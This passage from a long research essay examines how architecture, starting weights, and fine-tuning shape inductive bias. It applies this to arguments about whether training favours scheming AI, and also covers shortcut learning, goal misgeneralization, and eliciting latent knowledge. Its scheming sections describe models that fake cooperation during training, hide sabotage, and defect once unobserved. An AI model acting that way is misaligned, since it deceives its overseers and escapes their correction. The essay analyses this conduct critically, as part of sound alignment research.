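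Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example. The intended rule takes 400 bits and wastes 0.1 bits per example. A third rule, which uses every cue in the data, takes 2,400 bits and wastes none.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Rule using every cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 500 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,400** | 2,400 |
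| 100,000 | 30,100 | 10,400 | **2,400** |

The learner switches to the intended rule at 1,500 examples and away from it at 20,000. The second switch can be harmful if some of the cues are specific to the sources of the training data. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with two added cues, a colour that served as a simple shortcut and a set of watermarks that took many bits to learn. They report that the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

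The architecture affects L(p), which plays the same role here as −log2 P(f) in random sampling. If a new architecture made the intended rule 100 bits longer, the first switch would happen at 2,000 examples instead of 1,500. With a million examples, a 100-bit change would make no difference.

But this holds only if the rules make different predictions on the training data. If two rules agree on every training example, they have the same D(p), and their totals differ only by the difference in L(p), however large N becomes. More data of the same kind cannot outweigh the bias, so the architecture matters most when the training data are ambiguous.

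### Starting weights

The starting weights can affect the result through their size or through what they already encode. To study size, Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer residual network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with plain SGD and a low learning rate. The network fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every starting size, but its accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 did not close this gap.

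A network with two weights shows why the effect of the starting weights can last. Suppose it computes a·b·x and the correct product ab is 1. Gradient descent with tiny steps never changes a² − b², so training from a = 3 and b = 0 ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, while training from a = 0.1 and b = 0 ends with both weights close to 1. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² and so gradually erases the difference between the two results.

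Other training methods erased most of the effect in the larger network too. The gap was 4.3 percentage points with the optimizer Adam and disappeared with a standard SGD recipe that included weight decay and a higher learning rate, where accuracy reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from these features of training, not from the architecture's prior over functions.

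The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training erased the effect of the weights' starting size. It cannot show whether training would also erase the architecture's effect, because every run used the same architecture. The prior over functions was also probably similar at every starting size, because the network used batch normalization. This rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, so the size of most weights hardly affects what the network computes.

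Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared architectures directly, before and after giving them better starting weights. They found these weights by meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. For each task, the network takes one step from its starting weights θ,

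θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where L is the error on a few examples, α contains a separate step size for each weight, and ⊙ means that each is multiplied by its own part of the gradient. An outer loop then adjusts θ and α to reduce the error of the updated network θ′ on other examples from the same task. The researchers did this for fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, and meta-trained 430 models in all. For comparison, they trained the same designs from random weights for up to 200 steps.

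The first task was to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from a few labelled objects, encoded either as four bits or as small images. With five examples, accuracy across architectures and encodings ranged from 63.5% to 73.4% when starting from random weights, and from 82.3% to 85.8% when starting from meta-learned weights. The meta-learned weights thus removed most of the effect of architecture and encoding.

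The second task was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after five examples of each, where random guessing gives 5% accuracy. The test characters came from alphabets not used in meta-learning.

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-learned on 30 alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
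| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

The transformer started far behind the convolutional network, but meta-learning on all 30 alphabets brought it to within about five points. The LSTM stayed far behind, so good starting weights do not always make up for an unsuitable architecture. The architecture also mattered more when meta-learning covered a narrower range of alphabets. In that case, the convolutional network kept 95% of its accuracy, while the transformer kept 62%.

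In the third task, the networks had to learn from noisy examples to compute the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by some m. In the hardest version, meta-learning used values of m from 1 to 20, and the test used values from 21 to 40. The table gives the mean squared error after 100 examples, with the inputs written in binary.

| Architecture | m from 1 to 20, meta-learned start | m from 21 to 40, meta-learned start | m from 21 to 40, random start |
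|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.10 | 52.4 | 25.1 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 112.8 | 21.8 |
| Transformer | 0.20 | 77.7 | 38.2 |

On the larger values of m, every architecture did worse starting from its meta-learned weights than from random ones. The random networks took ten steps instead of one, but even after a single step their errors were only 38 to 43. The LSTM, which had been best on the familiar values, was the worst on the larger ones. In the examples that Bencomo and colleagues plotted, an LSTM kept producing curves like those from meta-learning, even though the new examples clearly fit a different curve.

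Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights, except when a network has to generalize far beyond the tasks it was meta-trained on. Meta-learning also set the step sizes, so the starting weights may not account for the whole effect. The networks were very small, mostly with 8 to 64 units per layer.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text before fine-tuning it to follow instructions and behave as they intend. Alignment training therefore starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones, and the bias that matters at this stage comes from the architecture and those weights together.

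The neural tangent kernel, K, depends on the network's current weights. In a random network, K reflects only the architecture, the input encoding and the random draw of weights, but after pretraining it also reflects what the model has learned. So training on an English request can change the model's answer to the same request in French, even though they share few tokens.

A simple solution in fine-tuning is therefore one that requires only a small change to what the model already computes. In the formula of Marty and colleagues, L(p) becomes the number of bits needed to describe a rule given what the pretrained model has already learned. Rules that are complex for a random network can thus become simple after pretraining. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with meta-learned initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture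 needed about 20,000 when starting from random weights.

Their own experiment is a useful but imperfect model of this situation, because meta-learning selects weights for fast learning on a known family of tasks, while pretraining selects them for predicting text. It is also unclear how far the saddle-to-saddle account applies, because pretrained weights are neither small nor random. However, Zhang and colleagues found that linear networks can learn in stages from large starting weights, as long as those weights have low rank.

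Some direct evidence comes from Gelberg and colleagues, who removed the positional encoding from pretrained language models. Their results suggest that pretrained weights can remain useful after a change of architecture, but removing the encoding had a large effect on texts longer than those in training. The architecture can thus matter most on inputs unlike those in training, as in the experiment with ancient alphabets.

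Das and colleagues cite evidence that the random seed affects both pretraining and fine-tuning of language models, but their own experiments cover only image networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning experiments on misaligned behaviour start from pretrained models, so they measure the combined bias of the architecture and pretraining. To isolate the architecture's effect, researchers would have to pretrain two architectures on the same text, fine-tune both on the same ambiguous training set, and compare which rule each one learns.

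## The argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simple

A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to some later goal of its own. For example, a model that wants to collect as many gold coins as possible in the long run might follow instructions during training so that its developers don't change that goal, then stop following them once the developers can no longer correct it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

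A schemer and a model with the intended goal can give the same answers throughout training. The data then fit both equally well, so the inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares this to training a network on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, but when the colours are swapped at test time, the network classifies by colour. Hubinger expects training to favour schemers in a similar way, partly because their goals can be simple.

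### Counting schemers and measuring their goals

People often run two arguments together here. One is about how many schemers there are, and the other is about how simple each of them is. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer gets a high reward only if it has a fairly specific goal. If training rewards gold coins, the goal has to be gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
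2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because playing along in training serves nearly all of them.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get a high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that playing along works, for instance because it stops training from changing the model's goal. Nothing in the argument mentions simplicity.

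The simplicity argument in Hubinger's talk has different premises:

1. On demanding enough tasks, every successful model needs a good model of the world and a good general method for reaching goals. These parts are about equally complex in all the candidates.
2. The candidates therefore differ in complexity mainly through their goals.
3. A model with the intended goal has to specify that goal, or specify where to find it, and this takes longer the more complicated the goal is. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal there is.
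4. Training favours models with short descriptions.
5. So if the intended goal is complicated enough, training favours a schemer.

Hubinger explains the candidates by analogy with people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal wants something else, such as to do mathematics, but obeys to stay out of hell. A person can be like Christ in only one way and like Luther in a few, but someone who obeys for Pascal's reason could have any goal.

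Hubinger uses this count as a first approximation to simplicity. Carlsmith objects that this confuses the simplicity of a hypothesis with the simplicity of a model. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". The first hypothesis is simpler only in the sense that it is more probable. Similarly, a large number of possible schemers would make "training produces a schemer" probable without making any individual schemer simple.

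The arguments also lead to different predictions about a schemer's goals. If training strongly favours simple goals and the path training takes does not affect the result, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith's example is "maximize hydrogen", which the model would learn even if its training had involved only gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training. But if relevance to training makes a goal simpler for the model, it also makes the intended goal simpler.

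Premise 3 depends on the task more than on the architecture. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that predictive models are the easiest known case for giving a model the goal its developers intend, because predicting text is such a simple goal. The simplicity argument is therefore weak for pretraining. It applies better to later training, where the intended goal is something like "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way".

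### When the route through training matters

Premise 4 treats training as a search that settles on the simplest solution. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs converge on essentially the same model, whatever happened early on. Under high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things determines how it ends up.

Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Grokking suggests low path dependence, because a network can spend a long time on poor solutions and still arrive at the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent reaches a given function about as often as random sampling does also suggests low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized in completely different ways, and that reinforcement learning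 runs with identical settings can succeed or fail. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but the later experiments on optimizers and starting weights make it harder to assume in general.

For high path dependence, Hubinger gives a separate argument. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals, such as "go to the right-hand side of the screen" in a game where the coin is always on the right. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. At that point it knows more about what its developers want than its rough goals reflect, and training can close this gap in several ways:

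- It can keep correcting the rough goals until they match the intended one. Each correction brings a smaller gain than the last.
- It can replace them with a pointer to the model's concept of what the developers want. The pointer has to be exactly right, and a nearly right one can fail badly. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow a person if a person is there when it hatches.
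- It can extend the rough goals into the long term. The model then has a reason to use everything it knows about training to score well.

Hubinger expects the last of these because it is a small change with a large and immediate gain. Afterwards, the model's goal no longer affects its score, so training does little to correct the goal.

This argument depends on the order in which a model learns things, not on a simplicity bias. If a model learned an accurate version of the intended goal before it understood its own training, becoming a schemer would bring no gain. Architectures and optimizers can change the order in which networks learn things. However, the experiments that show this concern waves, directions in data and attention heads, and they provide no evidence about which architecture would learn goals sooner.

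The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. As Carlsmith points out, a schemer plays along with training to protect its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even when the model plays along, a model whose goal is not the simplest cannot protect it this way and has less reason to scheme.

### The parody about overfitting

In 2024, Belrose and Pope objected that the counting argument's reasoning would also support false conclusions, and they gave a parody as an example. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so according to the parody, training should produce one that overfits.

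Their example is the addition of two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. A network trained on 992 questions could fit them with any of 19,999^99,999,008 functions, almost all of which are wrong on almost every new question. Networks trained on those 992 questions still generalize, although they can overfit. When researchers reward a network for errors on held-out examples, it fits its training data almost perfectly but does no better than chance on new data.

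Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely just because we don't know which are favoured. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied that the count in the parody should be of algorithms, meaning ways of computing a function, and that a simple function has far more of them. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores whatever follows an end marker. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 programs compute it. A table of memorized answers that takes 600 bits leaves only 400 free, so 2^400 programs compute it. In general, a function that takes K bits is computed by a fraction 2^(−K) of all programs. The simple rule therefore has 2^500 times as many programs as each individual table, and the count no longer predicts overfitting.

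This reply defends the counting argument by turning it into a simplicity argument. The share of 2^(−K) is the prior over functions from earlier sections, with a slope of a = 1. Belrose answered that neural networks don't search over programs, since a network has a fixed structure, number of weights and running time. Hubinger agreed that programs are only a convenient model, and asked critics to reason from any consistent prior they prefer.

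For a network, the natural things to count are settings of the weights, and the architecture determines how many settings compute each function. Counting functions instead gives a false prediction for ordinary ReLU networks. It is nearly right for a network that Teney and colleagues built to have no preferred frequency. That network fitted its training pixels, but its outputs for the other pixels were no more than guesses. So neither side can settle the matter without specifying the architecture.

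The parody refutes the step from "there are more schemers" to "training will produce one", but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. Overfitted networks fail on new examples of the kind they trained on, while a schemer gets those right, so the fact that networks generalize well isn't evidence against scheming.

Carlsmith does not endorse the strict version of the counting argument either. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still choose Mexican food because he prefers it. Even a very large majority of schemers might not matter. Suppose there were 2^100 goals that lead to scheming for every one that does not, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining goals. Then 100 extra steps would be enough to find the non-scheming goal, and a large training run may have more than a million.

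Carlsmith is moved by a "hazy" counting argument, in which the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals lead to it and nobody knows which kind of model training tends to produce. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have said the same about overfitting. That is true, but it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks, and the evidence that removed the worry came from experiments.

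### An architecture acts as a language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to measure the simplicity of a network's algorithm. Re-writing simplicity measures the length of the shortest program that expresses the algorithm in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity measures how many of the network's own parameters the algorithm uses. Carlsmith prefers the second because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

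Parameter simplicity depends on the architecture, since a looped transformer can repeat a rule without using more parameters. Re-writing simplicity depends on the programming language and seems not to depend on the architecture. There is usually no reason to think that a network is biased towards functions that are short to write in Python in particular.

The usual reply is that the choice of language only adds a constant. If a translator from language U to language V takes c bits, any program in U also works in V once the translator is placed in front of it. Hence

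K_V(f) ≤ K_U(f) + c

and c is the same for every f. For a file of a million bits, a translator of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) makes little difference.

The argument about schemers compares two short things, however. Suppose a schemer's goal s is shorter than the intended goal g by a gap of G bits in language U. Let c be the length of the translator from U to V, and c′ the length of the one from V to U. Then K_V(s) is at most K_U(s) + c, and K_V(g) is at least K_U(g) − c′, so

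K_V(g) − K_V(s) ≥ G − (c + c′)

The schemer's goal is certain to be shorter in both languages only if the gap in one language exceeds the combined length of the two translators. If each translator is 8,000 bits long, the gap must exceed 16,000 bits. A gap of a few dozen bits could disappear or reverse in the other language.

This is a worst case, and two languages may differ far less on the goals that matter. Carlsmith notes that measures of simplicity often agree, though he does not want to assume that they all track one objective property. But anyone who relies on this agreement has to show that it holds for the goals and architectures in question. It fails for parity, which has a short Python program but which transformers with random weights rarely compute.

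One could define the language by the architecture and call −log2 P(f) the length of f. Premise 4 would then be true of random weights by definition, but it would not show which goals are short. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about the theoretical bound on P(f), and finds the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity more informative because they use a measure chosen in advance.

### Fifty bits

To estimate the likely size of the gap, Carlsmith starts with the number of parameters needed to represent a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as "honesty". Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

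But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to appear aligned. Since every candidate already has them in its model of the world, the relevant comparison is how many extra parameters it takes to make one of them the goal, which Hubinger describes as adding a pointer. The Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi may take more parameters to learn than the idea of pleasure, but it is not obvious that it takes more to pursue.

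Pointers could still differ in length. If a model stored its concepts in a numbered list, number 15 would take 4 bits to write and number 125,355 would take 17. A schemer could have whichever suitable goal came earliest in the list. To limit how much this could save, Carlsmith considers a model with 2^50 concepts (about 10^15). Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own pointer, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits per pointer on average. If a non-schemer's simplest goal has a pointer of about average length, a schemer saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, this is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

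Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably tiny. Whether that is right depends on how simplicity affects training. On one view, a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses that raise the reward. Fifty parameters in a trillion would then make no noticeable difference. On the other view, training favours simple models over and above their reward, and 50 bits can matter enormously. If the prior over goals has the form 2^(−aK), a goal that is shorter by G bits is 2^(aG) times more likely:

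| Gap between the two goals | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 10^15 to 1 | 3 × 10^7 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 10,000 bits | 10^3010 to 1 | 10^1505 to 1 | 10^301 to 1 |

These odds are an illustration and do not come from Carlsmith or Hubinger. Nobody has measured *a* for goals. It has been measured only for small networks that compute functions of a few bits, where its value depends on the size of the weights. The assumption that a prior over goals has this form is also a guess.

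Hubinger suggests that developers could overcome a 10-bit disadvantage with a simple technique such as combining several models, while a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a completely different way of training. A modest change in *a* would still leave the intended goal far behind if the gap were 10,000 bits. If the gap were 50 bits, the same change would reduce near certainty to odds that other influences could easily outweigh.

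There would still be a case for schemers if a were small. Suppose that one in a thousand of the 2^50 concepts, or about a trillion, would lead to scheming if it became the model's goal. With a = 0, simplicity would have no effect and every goal would be equally likely, so a schemer would be about a trillion times more likely than a model with one particular intended goal. The argument would then depend on the number of scheming goals instead of their simplicity. It would also depend on treating goals of equal length as equally likely, which Belrose and Pope reject, and it leaves out the possibility that many different pointers lead to the intended goal.

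Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest goal of each kind has a similar limit. As with functions, if a is below 1, complicated goals can be numerous enough to hold most of the total probability. Comparing the simplest goals is then little help in predicting which kind of model to expect.

### The cost of extra reasoning

Schemers also have a disadvantage, because they need to reason more. According to Carlsmith, a schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It also has to keep checking whether to stop cooperating, while its developers may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to hide that too.

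A rough calculation compares this extra computation with the parameters saved by a simpler goal. Suppose a model performs 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input and uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to decide to play along. By the generous estimate above, a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The first share is a thousand times larger, so Carlsmith expects the extra computation to outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. Both effects are small enough that other influences, such as when developers stop training, could hide them.

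Even a very small loss of performance could outweigh a 50-bit advantage. In the formula from Marty and colleagues, wasted bits add up over the training data, so with a billion examples, wasting 0.00000005 bits per example cancels the advantage. But if the model has computation to spare, the schemer's extra reasoning wastes no bits.

Carlsmith warns that the calculation may not apply to models whose architecture lets them reuse layers, reason about several things in parallel or keep a memory. Suppose the same model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and makes the decision to play along only once. The ten steps for that decision are then 0.0001% of its 10 million steps in sequence, the same share as the parameters. Running the layers several times per token would lower the share further. More steps in sequence therefore weaken the speed argument without making a schemer's goal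 any simpler.

Architecture could also strengthen the simplicity argument. One objection to the argument is that a schemer must be more complex because it has to model its training as well as its own goal. Hubinger replies that a schemer needs more computation but not more weights, because it can work out what its developers want each time, using knowledge that every candidate model has. This works better in an architecture that can carry out long calculations with few weights. Carlsmith responds that the habit of reasoning this way may need weights of its own.

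Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that developers can use this against them. He cites an experiment on language models of different sizes trained to translate. The smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text, and larger ones did better. He infers that a preference for fast models harms performance, so developers will move away from it. The experiment is weak support for this, because the smallest model that fits the data has the fewest parameters as well as the least computation. By Carlsmith's parameter measure, the result counts just as much against a preference for simplicity. Looped models would allow a cleaner test, since developers can change their computation without changing the number of parameters.

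Models that reason in writing have since provided some evidence. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) argues that the extra time scheming takes probably doesn't matter for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It predicts with 75% confidence that if such a model began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, similar training would not remove that passage, even with a mild penalty on length. The older arguments might then have led one to expect scheming, but the post reports no trace of it in the model's written reasoning in ordinary training, even though the developers put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless.

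The post attributes this mainly to pretraining. Reinforcement learning adds little information to what a model has learned from human text. In that text, people who work hard on mathematics problems are rarely pursuing a secret plan. The same weights also produce both short answers and long reasoning, so a model that is benign in one is probably benign in the other. For the first models that can speed up alignment research tenfold, the post lowers its estimate of scheming from about 25% to about 15%.

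One reply to the post points to an OpenAI model that, during reinforcement learning, reasons at great length about how its answers will be graded. The post's author answers that the examples of this reasoning come from environments designed to tempt models into breaking rules. A schemer would guess at the grading, but so would a model that seeks reward and has no long-term goal.

### Which versions depend on the architecture

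| Argument | What it relies on | What a new architecture could change |
|---|---|---|
| Strict counting | All models with a high reward are equally likely | How likely each of them is |
| Hazy counting | Nobody knows what training prefers | Nothing, until someone measures the preference |
| Simplicity, with a gap of dozens of bits | A steep prior and a particular language | The size of the advantage, and even its direction |
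| Simplicity, with a gap of many thousands of bits | The intended goal is very long, even for a model that already understands it | Probably little |
| High path dependence | Models understand their training before their goals are accurate | The order of learning |
| Speed | Extra reasoning costs performance | The price of extra reasoning |

The simplicity argument would be robust if the gap were very large, but Carlsmith's reasoning about pointers suggests that it is small. Defenders could answer that "point at what the developers want" hides most of the difficulty, as in the duckling example. If it takes thousands of bits to specify whose wishes count and how to interpret them, the choice of language matters much less, but nobody has measured that number either.

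Arguments against schemers can depend on the architecture just as much. Belrose and Pope suggest that modern networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would make it hard for them to carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. This fits networks with residual connections in which each layer makes a small change, but it fits less well when a model runs its layers repeatedly or writes out its reasoning, because both allow many more steps.

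Whether the bias towards low-frequency functions counts against schemers depends on how the network represents its input. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching, which looks like a high-frequency function of the raw input. But two prompts that differ by a few words can be far apart inside a model that has learned to tell a test from real use. For later layers, switching behaviour between them could then be a slowly varying function. Sampling networks with random weights on raw inputs would miss this, because the representation is learned in training.

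The explanation based on pretraining depends less on the architecture, because different designs can learn from the same human text. But it assumes that the model's intermediate reasoning stays close to that text. One reason the post gives for this assumption is that a single pass through current models has too few steps for the kind of scheming that training might reward, so the model would have to do some of it in writing. An architecture that can take many more steps between written tokens would weaken the assumption and leave developers with less written reasoning to check.

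## Shortcuts, honest reporting and traits that generalize

Scheming is one of several ways a model could do well in training without learning what its developers intended. It could also learn an easier stand-in for the intended goal, report what people would believe instead of what is true, or acquire a broad trait from narrow training. In each case at least two rules fit the training data, and the prediction depends on which is easier to learn.

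### Shortcuts across architectures

A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the training labels but is not the intended rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tested a wide range of architectures for reliance on shortcuts. Each feature in its main datasets is a position on a line. In the simplest features, one class lies left of zero and the other lies right, so a single cut separates them. In the complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

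Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (a recurrent design related to the LSTM) all relied entirely on the feature that needed the fewest cuts, even when that feature had five bands and the others had seven. In one test, a fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units used the one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

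When pictures joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, four well-known image networks classified them by the digit alone, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Fully connected networks also relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time rather than complex seven-band features that were always right. Neither averaging several networks nor training them on inputs altered to cause mistakes made them use the complex features.

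The result held in every architecture tested, but the study did not include transformers. The networks still relied on the simplest feature when the activation function changed.

Teney and colleagues got a different result by varying a constant that multiplied the input to each activation function. They trained two-layer networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations on images of a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. The networks had to predict a number between 0 and 1, and in the training data both the digit and the intensity of the colour gave that number. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. With an intermediate one, they did best on the digit, and with a larger one their accuracy on the digit fell again.

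So a design choice can make a network learn the intended feature instead of the shortcut without changing the data. But the best constant could be identified only by using test images whose colour no longer matched the label. Developers who can make such images already know the shortcut, and could add some of the images to the training data instead.

### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, meaning how often it gives the right label, from its availability, or ease of extraction. They generated inputs from two hidden numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c:

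x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more informative. The researchers set the availability before training, so the explanation is not circular.

Shortcut bias here means a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. In one set of experiments, the shortcut predicted the correct label 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was 64 times larger. ReLU networks relied too much on the shortcut, and deeper ones relied on it even more. In a separate comparison, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks.

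The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape represented one of the features. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

These results suggest that shortcuts are hard to predict from a general measure of simplicity. Both hidden numbers are linear functions of the input, so they are equally simple by frequency, by the number of cuts and by description length. Random ReLU networks also compute functions of about the same complexity at every depth, but the shortcut bias of trained networks grew with depth. Sampling random weights would not have revealed either effect.

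The neural tangent kernel explains part of this. Hermann and colleagues prove, with some approximations, that availability causes a bias in wide two-layer ReLU networks but not in linear ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in realistic datasets. It checks how closely the labels that a feature would assign to the training examples align with the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. The kernel depends on the architecture, so the same feature can be more available in one architecture than in another.

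### Goals in games and mazes

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can similarly learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level.

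Different parts of the same agent can learn different stand-ins for the goal. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and both used the same convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor went straight through the wall in all 114 trials. This is because the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

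All these experiments used the same convolutional architecture, with residual connections and no memory. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive bias. They mention a different inductive bias as a possible remedy but did not test one.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Such agents therefore seem to favour colour over shape, which suggests that colour is simpler for this kind of network.

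In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze and traced much of the effect to the input encoding. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it with either. When agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many went to the line. The likely explanation is that an agent using the red grid hardly sees the green line and goes to the gem, while one using the green grid sees both objects.

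To test this, they measured whether each agent preferred a red or a green line on a black background. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it navigated as well as the others.

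*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference. Brown and Young also trained convolutional agents in mazes with the same learning algorithm, PPO, but used objects in three colours and four shapes. Their agents generalized more by shape than by colour. Crosses had the most influence on what the agents pursued, and the colour black had the least. We therefore can't predict whether an agent will follow colour or shape just from knowing that it is convolutional.

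The order of training also mattered. Brown and Young trained some agents on one object and then on another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger and they learned much less about the second object's new features. In some cases, swapping the stages changed the final preferences considerably.

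The preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 90% of held-out pairs. An argument about the simplest goal would have to account for this history, because reusing a feature that an agent already values is easier than learning a new one.

### Reporting the truth or predicting a belief

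In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases that people can label, and at least two rules for answering fit those cases.

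| What happens | Rule 1: report what the predictor represents | Rule 2: predict what a person would believe | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the video is clear | There | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Gone | There | There |

Christiano and colleagues worry that the second rule may be simpler. The first rule has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. If a powerful predictor models the world in terms that people do not use, the translation could be very long and could get longer as the predictor improves. The second rule only needs a model of how people interpret a video. That model stays about the same length however strange the predictor's concepts become, and the predictor may already contain such a model.

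Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because only the second rule can predict them. Suppose people mislabel one example in a thousand. In the formula that Marty and colleagues used to model simplicity bias, the first rule incurs a penalty of about 0.011 bits per example, or about 1,100 bits over 100,000 examples. The first rule would have to be at least that much shorter for the formula to favour it over a rule that predicts every mistake. More data of the same kind would increase the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, both rules fit the data equally well, and the choice between them depends on the inductive bias.

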